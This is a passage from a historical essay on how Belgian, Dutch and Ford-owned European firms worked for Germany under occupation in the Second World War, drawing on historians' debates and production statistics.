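- They should not make arms or munitions.
- They should not start new product lines or expand their factories.
- They should share German orders among themselves in proportion to their size.
- They should not seek to enrich themselves, since the penal code forbade trading with the enemy for that purpose as well as arming him.

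Galopin wrote that resuming work was justified only if firms made the goods least directly useful to armies, and only as much as the population's subsistence required. The committee therefore set a target of 6 billion Belgian francs a year in exports to Germany, which it calculated from the amount of food the country needed to import.

The First World War made this reasoning persuasive. Much of Belgian industry had stood idle during that war, and according to 1914-1918-online, output in branches such as steel and sugar fell to about a third of its 1913 level. The Germans began deporting workers in 1916 and also dismantled factories. After the war, Belgian industry had outdated plant and lagged behind its competitors. Foreign relief had fed the population during the war, but in 1940 Galopin's circle already knew that no American food would come. An industrialist who remembered all this could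 sincerely believe that closing his works would deprive his employees of food, homes and eventually jobs. He would also have noticed that the course he thought patriotic was, for the time being, profitable.

Galopin stated openly that the clause on sharing orders had a second use. If every firm in a branch took its portion, nobody could single out one director as unpatriotic. Verhoeyen calls this an insurance policy for the postwar period.

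### Arms, coal and steel

The rule was easiest to apply at FN, the arms maker at Herstal, near Liège. Galopin had managed the company before 1914 and now chaired its board, according to the biographical article *Alexandre Galopin*, so the ban on weapons directly affected his own company. The Germans put FN under a Verwalter, a German administrator. The ban therefore kept the Belgian directors out of arms production, but the Germans still controlled the factory. Verhoeyen reports that some other industrialists asked for an administrator themselves, so that he would bear the responsibility for military deliveries.

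The Galopin doctrine permitted coal production. In September 1940 the Belgian mines accepted delivery schedules from a German office that allocated coal across western Europe, and about a fifth of their output went to France, Luxembourg and Germany. Mining less coal would not have hurt the Germans much, because their deliveries had priority and any shortfall reduced Belgium's own share.

Steel was difficult to place under the doctrine. Galopin admitted that crude steel could be worth as much to an enemy as shells, but he had to set a limit on acceptable production somewhere. *The Baron de Launoit* (1974), by the American historian John Gillingham, reproduces a table of shipments from fifteen works between June 1940 and September 1944. The groupings and percentages below are calculated from that table.

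| Destination of the steel | Tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exported directly for German needs | 1,132,066 | 24.5% |
| Sold in Belgium, then exported in other goods for German needs | 1,048,149 | 22.7% |
| Private customers in other countries | 216,459 | 4.7% |
| Belgian market | 1,235,526 | 26.8% |
| Re-rolling and processing | 931,727 | 20.2% |
| Special quota | 51,939 | 1.1% |

Forty-seven percent of the steel went to meet German needs, about twice the share of direct exports alone. The true share was probably higher, because some of the reprocessed steel must have gone into German orders, and the Belgian market included mines and railways that also served the occupier.

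In 1941 an order for steel billets raised the question of how narrowly Galopin defined "munitions". The German arms company Rheinmetall-Borsig had taken over workshops at Cockerill, a steelmaker in the Société Générale group, and wanted billets to make into 75 mm shells. Cockerill accepted an order for 940 tonnes. De Launoit refused the same order on behalf of his own steelmaker, Ougrée-Marihaye, and told Galopin that accepting it would add to the hostile talk about his firm. Galopin replied that firms should refuse only weapons, munitions and their parts, and could supply raw material that might end up in a shell. He added that in a total war every delivery helped the enemy, so any distinction between goods was largely subjective. De Launoit answered that by this reasoning a firm could make anything it normally made.

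De Launoit got the German military governor to cancel the order on the grounds that it threatened labour peace. A firm in Eschweiler, just over the German border, soon placed the same order in disguised form. This time Ougrée accepted it, and later renewed it twice. The billets went to Eschweiler and then back across the border to the Cockerill workshops, where Rheinmetall made them into shells.

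The producers of toluol, a coal by-product used to make TNT, were more reluctant. They refused a German demand for it in October 1941 until the senior official at the justice ministry found them legal cover. He ruled that they could treat their future output as if the Germans had already requisitioned it, since refusing might endanger the plants that made motor fuel. Ougrée then reported a yield well below the prewar rate, but all the toluol the industry produced went to German buyers.

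Nefors finds that firms systematically delayed semi-military orders. That may be true of heavy industry as a whole, but wire was an exception. Belgian wire makers complained until late 1942 that they were short of steel, then registered a large volume of German business. Monthly output rose from 8,000 or 9,000 tonnes to 20,000 by December. Ougrée made much of the wire, and its main products for Germany were barbed wire and steel for anti-submarine nets. According to Gillingham's evidence, the manufacturers' own association took the initiative. Its leading figure, Léon Bekaert, also sat on the Galopin committee.

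Luyten reports in a 2019 survey of the research that the doctrine guided coal and metals but not textiles or construction, where firms were generally readier to work for Germany. Many textile mills were small, and in Flanders their owners often sympathized with the German New Order. The mills also depended on scarce fibres, so an owner unwilling to work for Germany was more vulnerable than a steelmaker backed by a holding company. Flemish nationalists ran the new compulsory bodies in textiles and construction, and hoped to use them against the French-speaking business establishment in Brussels, to which Galopin belonged.

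### How the line moved from 1940 to 1942

On 1 April 1941 Galopin called about twenty lawyers, economists, industrialists and bankers to the Société Générale to reconsider the policy. The collaborationist press learned of the meeting, and the military administration asked him whether Belgian industry was about to stop. He assured the Germans that he had persuaded his guests to carry on.

In his second memorandum, in June, Galopin loosened the policy set out in the first. He said firms should now accept any German order that was not for arms or munitions in the strict sense, and industry should raise its output from 60 to 80 percent of the prewar level. The committee in effect doubled its export target, but the new target excluded sales to German agencies inside Belgium, which made up more than half of German purchases. A firm could therefore stay within the target and still sell cement for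 German airfields in Flanders.

According to the German reports that Gillingham used, Belgium produced goods worth 1.07 billion marks for Germany in 1941, 1.25 billion in 1942 and 1.26 billion in 1943 (these figures correct an evident misprint in his units). German orders took about a third of Belgian manufacturing in 1941 and two-thirds in 1942. Over the whole occupation, the total reached about 65 billion Belgian francs, which the suppliers received through Belgian banks.

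The ban on new manufactures also broke down. In the spring of 1943 the steelmakers adopted a German process that produced armaments-grade steel with less coke, because they feared that the Germans would otherwise cut their coke supply.

### What became of the three justifications

The aim of securing food was the first to fail. Belgian industrialists travelled to Germany in January 1941 to ask for deliveries, and Galopin went to Berlin to negotiate in March 1942, but neither trip achieved much. Belgians lived almost entirely on what their own farms grew. This was already clear by June 1941, and Verhoeyen points out that the condition in Galopin's first memorandum no longer held. The second memorandum put more weight on keeping Belgian industry competitive.

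The argument that production would protect workers from deportation lasted longer. In October 1942 the Germans introduced compulsory labour in the Reich, which according to Nefors affected about 200,000 Belgian workers. Gillingham argues that production could not have protected them, because until late 1943 no single German office controlled both orders and labour. When Belgian negotiators repeatedly offered production in exchange for keeping workers at home, the Germans replied that they had no authority to agree. Deportations and deliveries also rose together until the end of 1943.

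This last point is weaker than it looks. German demand drove both figures up, so they would have risen together even if orders had saved some workers. Nor can anyone know how many Belgians the Germans would have taken from idle factories. Gillingham's evidence that no German office had agreed to such a bargain is stronger. The threat of deportation also gave the Germans a new way to put pressure on firms. Hermann Röchling, the industrialist in charge of Belgian steel in the second half of the occupation, openly used it to get more output from them.

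Of the justifications for the policy, preserving the plant held up best, though it also most obviously served the owners' interests. Belgian industry came out of the war largely intact, with the same groups in control, and Verhoeyen credits the policy with helping the country recover quickly.

### The government in London and Galopin's death

The letters that Verhoeyen cites contradict the government's postwar suggestion that it had sent instructions from London and heard nothing back. In February 1941 Gutt wrote to an associate of Galopin's in Lisbon that hungry people must eat, that a country short of food must import it, and that to import it must export. He had not yet received Galopin's memorandum, but he had reached its central argument. In May he wrote to the head of the Belgian cement cartel that almost everything was now war material, that what mattered was how firms did the work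 and dealt with the Germans, and that he had full confidence in his friends.

According to Nefors, the government in London approved of Galopin's policy in the years before 1942. As the ministers committed themselves to an Allied victory, they began to put solidarity with the Allies ahead of Galopin's economic view of the national interest. Verhoeyen attributes much of the estrangement to a quarrel over the National Bank. The government was suing in the United States to recover Belgian gold that had reached Germany through the Banque de France, and to do so it had to argue that the National Bank's legal seat was in London. In January 1942 Gutt therefore telegraphed Galopin that the bank's governor in Brussels had to resign. Galopin kept the telegram to himself, and the governor stayed.

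In April Gutt sent word to another Brussels banker that Germany was already beaten. Galopin had observed in his June 1941 memorandum that industrialists would have to explain themselves only if Britain won. He continued the policy after a British victory had become the more likely outcome.

On 28 February 1944 gunmen from DeVlag, a pro-Nazi Flemish movement backed by the SS, killed Galopin at his home in Brussels. The Belgian broadcasts from London paid him no tribute, but the German military administration described his death as a loss to the German war economy and praised his efforts to overcome the growing reluctance of Belgian businessmen. Verhoeyen thinks this picture exaggerated. Even so, the German praise counts against seeing Galopin as a resister, just as his murder by DeVlag counts against seeing him as a friend of the New Order.

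### Baudhuin, Gillingham and the later historians

The economist Fernand Baudhuin, who had attended many of the committee's sessions and advised the Société Générale, published the first full defence of the policy in 1945. He argued that industry had worked to obtain food and protect labour, and that anything beyond this resulted from German coercion or from a few profiteers who ignored Galopin's limits.

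Gillingham used de Launoit to test the claim about profiteers, since nobody else in Belgian business was strong enough to lead a rival policy. In the summer of 1940 de Launoit seemed ready to lead one. The Dresdner Bank's representative in Brussels wrote that de Launoit was a notable exception to the coldness of Belgian business, appeared in public with Germans and was making big plans. Ougrée and Otto Wolff, a steel merchant in Cologne, agreed to act as each other's sales agents. The agreement might have given Ougrée privileged access to markets across German-controlled Europe.

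But the plan came to almost nothing. German steel orders soon went through the German steel cartel and a new Belgian syndicate, Sybelac, which left Wolff with no role in placing them. De Launoit was left with a reputation as a collaborator and spent the rest of the occupation trying to lose it. Postwar investigators credited him with 146.6 million francs in payments to resisters. Ougrée dismissed no workers and gave them extra food and wages, which de Launoit told his managers would improve discipline. According to the shipment table, 44 percent of Ougrée's steel served German needs, slightly less than the average of 47 percent. De Launoit had been the most enthusiastic of the big industrialists in 1940, yet his firm delivered about the same proportion as the others, which supports Gillingham's view that the industry's leaders were collectively responsible.

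Gillingham has more difficulty with coercion. He notes that the military government never had more than a thousand officials and that deliveries grew as German power declined, and concludes that Belgian willingness must explain much of the output. Yet he also argues that once firms had decided to stay open, they had little choice but to make whatever the Germans wanted, because Germany controlled their coal and had replaced their lost export markets. These positions are compatible only if the real choice was whether to stay in business at all. Gillingham argues that business leaders who seriously wanted to hurt the German war effort would have stopped all production except what was needed to heat, clothe and feed the population. He does not estimate how many people the Germans would then have deported or how much plant they would have dismantled, and he allows that the policy may yet prove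 to have served Belgium better than any alternative.

He concluded that Belgian business may have spared the country a harsher regime, but if so, "not because Belgian business resisted but because it collaborated effectively". Verhoeyen called this judgement too sweeping and the research behind it too thin. He argued that the same men collaborated in some matters and resisted in others, always to keep the economy in Belgian hands. In his 1990 book, Mark Van den Wijngaert also preferred the term "accommodation" to "collaboration". Luyten notes that the book drew mainly on papers that the committee's heirs had prepared for the military prosecutor in 1946.

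Nefors's full history of Belgian industry under the occupation, based on Belgian and German archives, has "collaboration" in quotation marks in its Dutch title. Nefors considers Galopin's motives at least partly sincere and stresses how little power Galopin had. Shortages of coal and iron ore, which even the German administration in Brussels could seldom remedy, determined output as much as any change in the attitude of Belgian businessmen.

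Nefors is convincing on the limits within which Galopin worked, but the meeting of April 1941 suggests that the policy was not entirely forced. Those present discussed whether to continue, at a time when the food argument was failing, and Galopin chose to expand production. His decision fits the definition of economic collaboration as cooperation that is at least partly chosen, even if individual steelworks had little choice.

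Profit does little to explain Belgian firms' economic collaboration. The profits that Belgian companies reported fell from 5.2 billion francs in 1939 to 2.9 billion in 1943, although prices had risen steeply. Ougrée declared a loss, but before depreciation and voluntary payments to staff it made a profit of 6.3 percent of turnover. These self-reported figures may understate profits, since de Launoit's group told its firms to keep secret accounts of their black-market earnings. Still, the owners seem to have been protecting their position more than making large profits.

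Luyten found that the occupation changed labour relations in ways that let employers hold down wages and so shift part of the policy's burden onto their workers. Official wages rose only once, by 8 percent in May 1941, while the official price of a cotton shirt went from 36 francs in May 1940 to 176 in July 1943.

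## Dutch firms, German contracts and the instructions of 1937

The Belgian bankers could cite only a disputed conversation, but the Dutch government had issued written instructions. In May 1937, three years before the invasion, the cabinet adopted the Aanwijzingen, which set out how public servants should behave under enemy occupation. The instructions addressed officials, not companies, but officials decided in the summer of 1940 whether Dutch factories could get raw materials for German orders.

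### Instructions that firms never received

The government marked the document secret and sent it to the ministries, the Queen's commissioners in the provinces and the mayors of the 1,054 municipalities. According to *De Jodenvervolging werd geen onderwerp van de ambtenarenzuivering* (Bakker, 2020), most of them left it in a drawer until after the capitulation, then read it with some surprise.

Under the first of the 31 articles in the 1937 instructions, officials were to stay at their posts in the interest of the population and do their work as well as they could, unless staying would benefit the enemy much more than the population. In economic matters the two benefits were hard to separate, because an official who found steel for a factory both kept its workers employed and supplied the German forces.

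Bakker describes the instructions as a restatement of the Hague Regulations. The main Hague rule on work for the enemy's war was Article 52, which banned compelled military work. The ban applied more clearly to making shells than to making ships' engines or army coats. Many officials complained that the instructions were vague. Bakker rejects this excuse in the case of deportation, because Article 20 plainly forbade removing inhabitants on a large scale to work elsewhere.

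A company director could not rely on the instructions directly, because they did not bind him and he would not normally have seen them. At most he could say that an official who had stayed in office under them had approved his contract or released the materials for it. Such approval was evidence of what the official thought acceptable, but the government in London might disagree.

The government in exile in London gave further guidance in October 1943, when Dutch industry had been working for Germany for more than three years. In a radio broadcast, Prime Minister Gerbrandy endorsed a commentary written by dismissed senior officials in the occupied country. The commentary ruled out any cooperation with the labour draft, the persecution of Jews or the taking of hostages.

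### Winkelman, Hirschfeld and the first contracts

General Winkelman's order of 18 May 1940 ended arms production for the Dutch forces but gave managers little guidance on what to do when the German army became the customer. On 24 May the secretaries-general began to act in place of the absent ministers, and their college more or less took over the role of the cabinet. But Bervoets (2014) points out in *Inventaris van het archief van het College van Secretarissen-Generaal, 1901-1944* that Hitler, Reich Commissioner Seyss-Inquart and his representatives dictated the most important decisions.

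H. M. Hirschfeld was responsible for industry as secretary-general for trade, industry and shipping. Klemann writes in *Belangrijke gebeurtenissen vonden niet plaats* (1999) that Hirschfeld was convinced that Germany had won the war and that the Netherlands had to adapt. Many people shared his assessment. Lak points out in *Doing Business with the Hun* (2016), a study of Dutch business under the occupation, that by June 1940 only Britain remained undefeated, and that it could not have beaten Germany alone.

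Unemployment was the more immediate concern. The Dutch authorities had banned dismissals right after the capitulation, but small or bombed firms still got permission to lay people off. Hitler also sent the Dutch army home, and by summer 400,000 to 500,000 men were out of work. The employers' federation advised its members to keep their staff as far as possible, which in practice meant taking German orders. In June Hirschfeld's department told the materials bureaus to supply raw materials for those orders.

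These bureaus, eventually twenty of them, each covered a branch of industry. They could require a firm to get a permit to trade, move or use a material, even one it already owned. Their tasks were to help businesses survive the war and to keep the population supplied. Their directors came from business and gave priority to the first task, so they readily released materials for attractive German contracts.

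The bureaus had large stocks to release. Before the invasion, the textile bureau and the mills of Twente had doubled the stock of raw cotton from 13,000 tons to 27,000. Britain had objected to such stockpiling because it feared that Germany would capture the goods. Before the end of 1940, two-thirds of the raw cotton and cotton yarn had gone to Germany, mostly as cloth. Hirschfeld began to worry only in 1941, when German orders had already used up stocks meant for the Dutch population.

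The Germans disagreed about what to do with Dutch industry. In June 1940 an official of the German leather office arrived to seize stocks just as an army officer was trying to get Dutch factories to make boots from them. Hermann Göring, who directed the German economy, wanted as many raw materials as possible taken to Germany. Seyss-Inquart wanted Dutch factories to process them, and Göring let firms keep a six-month supply.

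Seyss-Inquart set up a central office for German contracts, the Zentralauftragstelle (ZAST), to coordinate the work. Göring took it over in September 1940 and copied it in Belgium and France. ZAST placed orders worth 902 million guilders in 1940, equal to 15 percent of Dutch GDP in 1939. It placed 920 million in 1941, 794 million in 1942 and 868 million in 1943.

These sums understate how much the work grew. At first the price of an order included the materials. Later, German customers increasingly supplied the materials and paid Dutch firms only for processing, so the same number of guilders bought more Dutch labour in 1943 than in 1940. In 1943 the Netherlands had delivered a larger percentage of its orders than Belgium or France in 17 of 24 branches.

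### Klemann's figures

In his later article, Klemann (2008), in *Did the German Occupation (1940–1945) Ruin Dutch Industry?*, argues that industrial production did not fall until after the end of 1941, and that the first eighteen months of the occupation were the best in a decade. He based this on new statistics from his 2002 book on the Dutch economy between 1938 and 1948. The series in his 1999 article does not fully agree:

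| Year | Industrial jobs (thousands) | Gross return on capital | Industrial output (1938 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 860 | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1939 | 906 | 11.9% | 112 |
| 1940 | 908 | 14.2% | 106 |
| 1941 | 1,005 | 12.1% | 94 |
| 1942 | 951 | 7.9% | 78 |
| 1943 | 863 | 6.1% | 71 |
| 1944 | 818 | 3.0% | 57 |
| 1945 | 732 | 0.6% | 46 |
| 1946 | 1,003 | 11.4% | 75 |
| 1947 | 1,042 | 12.8% | 93 |
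| 1948 | 1,237 | 12.7% | 103 |

Jobs and profits suggest a boom in 1940 and 1941, but output in Klemann's series was already falling, perhaps partly because of how he calculated it. He distrusted the official production figures, because firms had many reasons to hide what they made, and estimated output from incomes instead. He took wages from the records of the state accident insurer and profits from the annual reports of 255 companies, added the two, and corrected the total for the rise in wholesale prices.

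This method can show a fall in output where there was none. Suppose a factory sells goods for 100 guilders, spends 50 on materials and has 50 left for wages and profit. The price of materials then rises by 40 percent, and the factory passes on the extra 20 guilders by charging 120. It makes as many goods as before, but correcting its 50 guilders of income for the 20 percent price rise gives less than 42. In 1940 and 1941 Dutch firms could pass on higher material costs while wages lagged behind, so the 1999 series probably exaggerates the early decline. Klemann called his price indexes far from ideal and said that better ones were on the way.

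The employment figures may instead overstate industrial activity. In the wool industry a worker normally tended two or three looms, but in 1941 only one, because yarn was short and mills could not dismiss workers. It seems safe to say that industry held up well until the autumn of 1941, but how well is less certain. "The best in a decade" is also a low standard, because the comparison is with the Depression years.

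The series also leaves out black-market production, except in food and leather. Tanners, for instance, got 15 to 20 percent more leather from a batch of hides than their bureau prescribed and sold the surplus illegally. Actual output in the later years was therefore higher than the table shows.

### Who gained, and the collapse after 1941

In 1941 employment rose by about 35 percent in shipbuilding and woodworking, 19 percent in construction and 18 percent in metals. German orders accounted for most of the growth in the shipyards and metalworks. Woodworking also gained from the demand for furniture in bombed Rotterdam.

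The highest profits were in industries to which German orders mattered little. In 1940 textile firms earned nearly two and a half times their 1938 return on capital, and food firms twice theirs. Textile firms profited mainly from selling their stocks at high prices. The metal industry received half of all ZAST orders, but its return was only 32 percent above the 1938 level in 1940 and 5 percent above it in 1941. In April 1941 ZAST complained that Dutch firms always shifted the risks onto the customer and announced that it would watch prices closely. From 1942 metal prices rose more slowly than those of industry as a whole.

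Workers gained jobs, but their real wages fell to 15 percent below the 1938 level. Many companies raised their dividends in the year of the defeat, and even Hans Fischböck, Seyss-Inquart's economic chief, rebuked them for doing so while wages were frozen.

A coal shortage ended the boom. The Dutch mines had to send so much coal to Germany in 1941 that too little was left for Dutch homes and factories in the severe winter that followed. Firms without German orders lost a quarter of their electricity, and in textiles only firms with German orders still got coal. Steel also ran short. In April 1942 German contracts required 60,000 tons of iron and steel, but only 18,000 arrived.

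That year Germany also began to draft Dutch workers in large numbers and to close factories it considered inessential. By September 1944, 4,333 industrial firms had shut, although many carried on as sales offices and had a competitor that was still open make their goods. Then the railway strike, the fuel shortage and the front line brought most of the remaining industry in the north and west to a halt.

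### Shipyards, Jaffa and Philips

The shipyards were the busiest part of Dutch industry. They worked for the German navy and for inland shipping, which had gained traffic because lorries lacked fuel. ZAST asked whether shipyard workers would accept a 60-hour week for extra rations. Klemann puts the yards' output at 15 percent above the 1938 level in 1942 and 21 percent above in 1943, though he warns that the price series behind these figures is unreliable. In 1944 shipbuilding made a loss, although its output was still above the 1938 level. Klemann took the title of his 1999 article from the Stapel shipyard's report on 1944, in which the firm wrote that important events had not taken place.

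Owners also invested in new capacity. De Schelde in Vlissingen built a hall for assembling aircraft engines, and a new yard went up at Bolnes because the large ones were full. The Germans later removed 2,537 machines from makers of ships and vehicles, but in 1946 the industry still had a third more machine power than in 1939.

Jaffa, an engineering works in Utrecht, lost half its orders in May 1940, when Dutch government contracts lapsed, and asked for permission to dismiss workers. German orders soon brought its workforce to a record size. By August 1942 the firm was under German administration, and the German navy was complaining that it could not put several vessels into service because Jaffa had not delivered the engines. Jaffa replied that it had not received the materials. In January 1944 Seyss-Inquart's office exempted its workers from the labour draft.

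Klemann reports that several important metal firms resisted so much in 1942 and 1943 that the Germans put them under administration, citing a German letter from Jaffa's archive. Thomassen, another engineering firm that came under a Verwalter (a German-appointed administrator), had orders from the Dutch railways and the oil company Bataafsche, whereas its competitor Stork worked mainly for the German navy and army. This difference may mean that Thomassen was also put under administration for resisting, but Klemann does not give the reason, and the Germans also appointed administrators to Jewish-owned firms.

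The owners of a metal firm that obstructed the Germans could lose control of it while the factory went on working for Germany. Firms in less strategic trades ran a different risk, since a mill without German orders might get no coal. Neither outcome necessarily ruined the firm. The chocolate maker Droste, for example, did well on its prewar stocks. It had to sell Germany cocoa beans with a book value of 166,000 guilders and received 260,000 for them, but could not replace them. It switched to products that needed less cocoa and spent 136,000 guilders on machines between 1940 and 1942, after spending only 500 in 1939.

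Just before the invasion, Philips, the electrical manufacturer in Eindhoven, tried to move machines and workers behind the flooded defence line in the west. During the occupation it employed men hiding from the labour draft, who often did very little work. The Germans took 2,121 of its machines. Heemaf in Hengelo, a company one-fiftieth the size of Philips, lost more than 5,000, though some of these may have been new products waiting for delivery.

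### Why older accounts saw only plunder

Older histories focused mainly on such losses. The economic historian Richard Griffiths wrote in 1990 that the occupation had ended in a food blockade and widespread pillage and left the country with much less capital. Klemann does not dispute the terror or the famine of the last winter, but thinks the memory of that winter has obscured the years before it.

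The government had its own interest in emphasizing the damage, because it was seeking German reparations and later Marshall aid. In 1945 it published a brochure whose cover showed a rake dragging goods eastwards from a map of the Netherlands. In 1948 the minister of economic affairs told the national statistics office that publishing certain postwar figures was undesirable for the time being because of the Marshall negotiations.

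Officials had carefully counted the stolen machines, but nobody had counted the new ones as carefully. Firms had bought machines to replace imports or fill German orders. They had also wanted to get rid of the cash from selling their stocks, because they distrusted the guilder, especially after the currency border with Germany opened in April 1941. According to Klemann, the machine power installed in Dutch industry was 27 percent higher in 1946 than in 1939. Horsepower does not measure wear, however, and firms bought some of these machines after the liberation. A standardized estimate by three other economic historians puts the fall in the stock of machinery between 1938 and 1946 at 30 percent. Klemann objects that this estimate assumes a normal relationship between output and investment, which did not exist during the war.

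### "Right", "wrong" and the owners' motives

The older histories also judged people. Loe de Jong, who wrote the standard Dutch history of the war, distinguished sharply between *goed* (right) and *fout* (wrong), with heroic resistance at one extreme and treason at the other. The historian J. C. H. Blom objected in 1983 that subjects that did not fit between these extremes had received no attention. Klemann adds that most people first wanted to get through the war with as little damage as possible, and he considers the moral division only marginally relevant to economic life.

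Owners may still have had different motives. In 1940 and 1941 German contracts brought work and at least some profit, and Klemann writes that people quickly pushed their scruples aside. From 1942 the contracts earned so little that profit can hardly have been the main attraction, although they still protected a firm's workforce and machines. Many owners said after the war that they had kept going to stop their workers being sent to Germany and to preserve their plant for reconstruction. The low profits make this more believable for the later years, but they do not show that the owners had no alternative, and Klemann leaves that question open.

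Firms with no German work often behaved in much the same way. The perfume maker Boldoot had to close in October 1943, when the authorities banned its product, but it kept its staff on the payroll until the liberation. In a letter to a member of the Boldoot family, its director explained that the business had to be intact when production became possible again. He did not mention patriotism. In Haarlem, manufacturers gave their workers extra food partly because they feared a revolution like the one that had threatened in 1918. They were also concerned about the labourers whom disreputable contractors were employing in the dunes. Before the Allied invasion, the manufacturers arranged with municipal officials for these labourers to start filling in anti-tank ditches as soon as the country was free, so that they would not be wandering about idle.

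## European subsidiaries of American companies

The owners of Ford's factories in Paris, Antwerp and Amsterdam were mostly in Michigan and England, out of Germany's reach, while the Dutch and Belgian manufacturers lived among the Germans who gave them orders. In 1940 the Germans put a manager from Ford's plant in Cologne in charge of all three Ford companies.

General Motors' subsidiary Opel and Ford's subsidiary Ford-Werke were in Germany, where the Nazi government had regulated them since 1933. Ford's French, Belgian and Dutch companies came under German control only with the invasion of 1940. When the United States entered the war in December 1941, the American shareholders of all these companies went from being neutrals to being enemies.

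Much of what is known about the Ford companies comes from Ford Motor Company's *Research Findings About Ford-Werke Under the Nazi Regime* (2001). Ford began the study in 1998 after a BBC inquiry about forced labour. That March, Elsa Iwanowa sued the company unsuccessfully, saying that the Nazis had abducted her from Russia as a teenager and made her work in Cologne. More than 45 researchers and translators gathered 98,000 pages of documents for the study.

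Ford paid for the study, so it is not independent. The political scientist Simon Reich, who wrote a commentary on the findings, says in ADL's *Ford and the Third Reich* that the company hired him as a consultant in November 1998. But the study cites documents for its claims in detail, and some of them are awkward for Ford. In a few places, Reich's conclusions are more favorable to the company than the evidence presented with them.

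### Who ran Ford-Werke before 1942

In 1939 Ford owned 81 percent of Ford-Werke. In March 1941 Ford-Werke raised its share capital from 20 to 32 million marks and sold the new shares through German banks, reducing Ford's stake to 55.75 percent. Ford approved the plan. Heinrich Albert, the Berlin lawyer who chaired the board, reasoned that a smaller majority would still keep Ford in control and reduce German hostility to a foreign-owned firm.

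Ford's majority shareholding gave it less control over its Cologne subsidiary than it would have had in another country. In February 1935 Albert recommended that headquarters in Dearborn, Michigan, send the subsidiary advice instead of instructions, because German tax law penalized companies that foreigners actively managed. No American or British director attended a board meeting after 20 April 1938.

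Dearborn could still remove a manager. In November 1938 Edsel Ford, the company's president, and his production chief Charles Sorensen met Albert and agreed to dismiss Erich Diestel, who ran Ford-Werke. Nazi officials had objected to Diestel since 1935 because he had a Jewish ancestor, and Sorensen had defended him. But by 1938 Dearborn had its own complaint, that he ignored company policy. Robert Schmidt and Erhard Vitger replaced him, although Sorensen had called Schmidt "absolutely incapable" two years earlier.

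After war broke out, Dearborn also lost much of its information about the business. On 27 November 1939 Albert told Sorensen that new German rules limited what he could report, even to shareholders and directors.

### The enemy-property custodians

In February 1940 German officials decided in principle to protect foreign-owned firms and keep them producing. They noted that Germany could ransom the firms back to their owners after the war. A Reich Commissioner for the Treatment of Enemy Property supervised such firms through custodians.

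On 15 May 1942 a Cologne court declared Ford-Werke to be under enemy influence and made Schmidt its custodian. He had to report to the commissioner every three months and get permission to buy property, open branches or change product lines. He could not contact the American shareholders without the commissioner's consent. A board of advisors replaced the directors, with Albert as chairman and the other German directors as members.

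The same people therefore went on running Ford-Werke, but they now answered to the German state. Albert had wanted to be custodian but did not get the post after the security police raised political objections. In September 1944 the Gestapo arrested him on suspicion of involvement in the plot against Hitler and held him for six months.

The other Ford companies also got custodians from the Cologne organization:

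| Company | Parent | German control from 1940 | Custody after US entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford-Werke | Ford Motor Company | Armaments authorities supervised production | Schmidt, from 15 May 1942 |
| Ford SAF (France) | Ford Motor Company | Schmidt as commissioner until January 1941 | Albert, from 26 May 1942 |
| Ford of Belgium | Ford Motor Company | Schmidt as commissioner | Ford-Werke personnel |
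| Ford of Holland | Ford of Britain, 60% | Schmidt as custodian from 13 June 1940 | Ford-Werke personnel |

### Ford SAF and Maurice Dollfus

Ford SAF, Ford's French subsidiary, was headed by Maurice Dollfus and had its main plant at Poissy, west of Paris. It made trucks and engine parts for the French forces at the start of the war, then supplied the German army from 1940 until the Liberation. Horn and Imlay (2014), in *The Politics of Industrial Collaboration during World War II*, examine how the company dealt with conflicting French, German and American demands and thrived.

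Schmidt wanted to combine Ford's European subsidiaries into one organization under German leadership. The occupied plants could no longer import American or British parts, so Cologne drew up a programme for exchanging parts and machines with Paris, Antwerp and Amsterdam. Dollfus did not want to take orders from Schmidt. In August 1940 he went to Berlin to see General von Schell, whose staff had also sent the German commissioners to Renault. The German authorities in Paris then agreed to let Dollfus manage the French plants independently.

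On 27 November Dollfus wrote to Edsel Ford that he had kept Ford SAF separate. Schmidt resigned as its commissioner in January 1941, though an employee from Cologne stayed on. Schmidt later blamed his resignation on the "passive resistance" of the French managers.

The managers resisted Cologne but still worked for Germany. A US Treasury report from about 1943, quoted in the Ford Motor Company study, found that Dollfus had worked with the German authorities so successfully that he largely displaced Schmidt. According to the report, he raised production above its peacetime level, mainly after Schmidt resigned, and supplied the German army with trucks and parts. Whether Ford SAF could have built more is disputed.

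Dollfus had practical reasons to keep Schmidt out. He complained in 1947 that Schmidt had taken machinery, parts and whole vehicles, sometimes without a receipt. Keeping control in Paris protected the American owners' property and Dollfus's own position. Each man had reason to blame the other after the war, so the Treasury's report is especially useful, although its investigators worked outside occupied France.

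The British bombed Poissy in March and April 1942. When Albert became custodian in May, the French directors attributed his appointment to armaments minister Albert Speer's attempts to coordinate French and German production. In January 1943, after continuing difficulties, including an attempt at sabotage, Speer's ministry moved to give Schmidt authority to bring Ford SAF into the Cologne programme. Dollfus later said that Schmidt tried to get rid of him that year.

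Under the programme, Ford SAF was to make parts for 2,000 trucks a month, and the French, Belgian and Dutch companies were each to assemble a third of the trucks. Ford SAF's own production never exceeded 900 trucks a month. British intelligence estimated its 1944 output at 400 to 500 vehicles a month, along with 1,000 engines.

### Antwerp and Amsterdam

Schmidt had more success in Belgium and the Netherlands. Ford's plants there had assembled vehicles from imported parts, and he converted both to full manufacturing.

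The Dutch company was a special case because its majority owner, Ford of Britain, was already an enemy company in 1940. Albert argued that only 24 percent of the Dutch company's capital was enemy property, presumably because Americans owned much of Ford of Britain. The Germans insisted on a custodian anyway. Albert and Schmidt consulted the Dutch manager, C.G.F. Stenger, about appointing Schmidt, since they all preferred someone from Ford to an outsider. The company then spent about a million guilders expanding the Amsterdam plant. Schmidt, who was not a neutral witness, called this investment entirely voluntary.

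In Belgium, Schmidt did more than look after the plant for its owners. In 1944 he pressed Ford of Belgium, which had 90 million Belgian francs of share capital, to issue another 60 million in shares to Ford-Werke, giving the Cologne company 40 percent ownership. He told the enemy-property commissioner that the shares would "secure German influence over the Antwerp company for the future". Ford of Belgium annulled the shares after the war because it had issued them under pressure.

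### Forced labour at Ford-Werke and Opel

The number of foreign workers in Ford-Werke's financial records rose from 314 in April 1942 to 1,932 in August 1944. They included prisoners of war and civilians from eastern and western Europe. Many lived in barracks beside the plant, watched by company guards and the Gestapo. Barbed wire surrounded the eastern workers' camp. Ford-Werke at first paid the eastern workers less than anyone else, and deductions took more than half of their wages. Several former workers remembered that food was short. The surviving parts of Cologne's wartime death lists name about 15 foreigners from the plant but do not give the cause of death.

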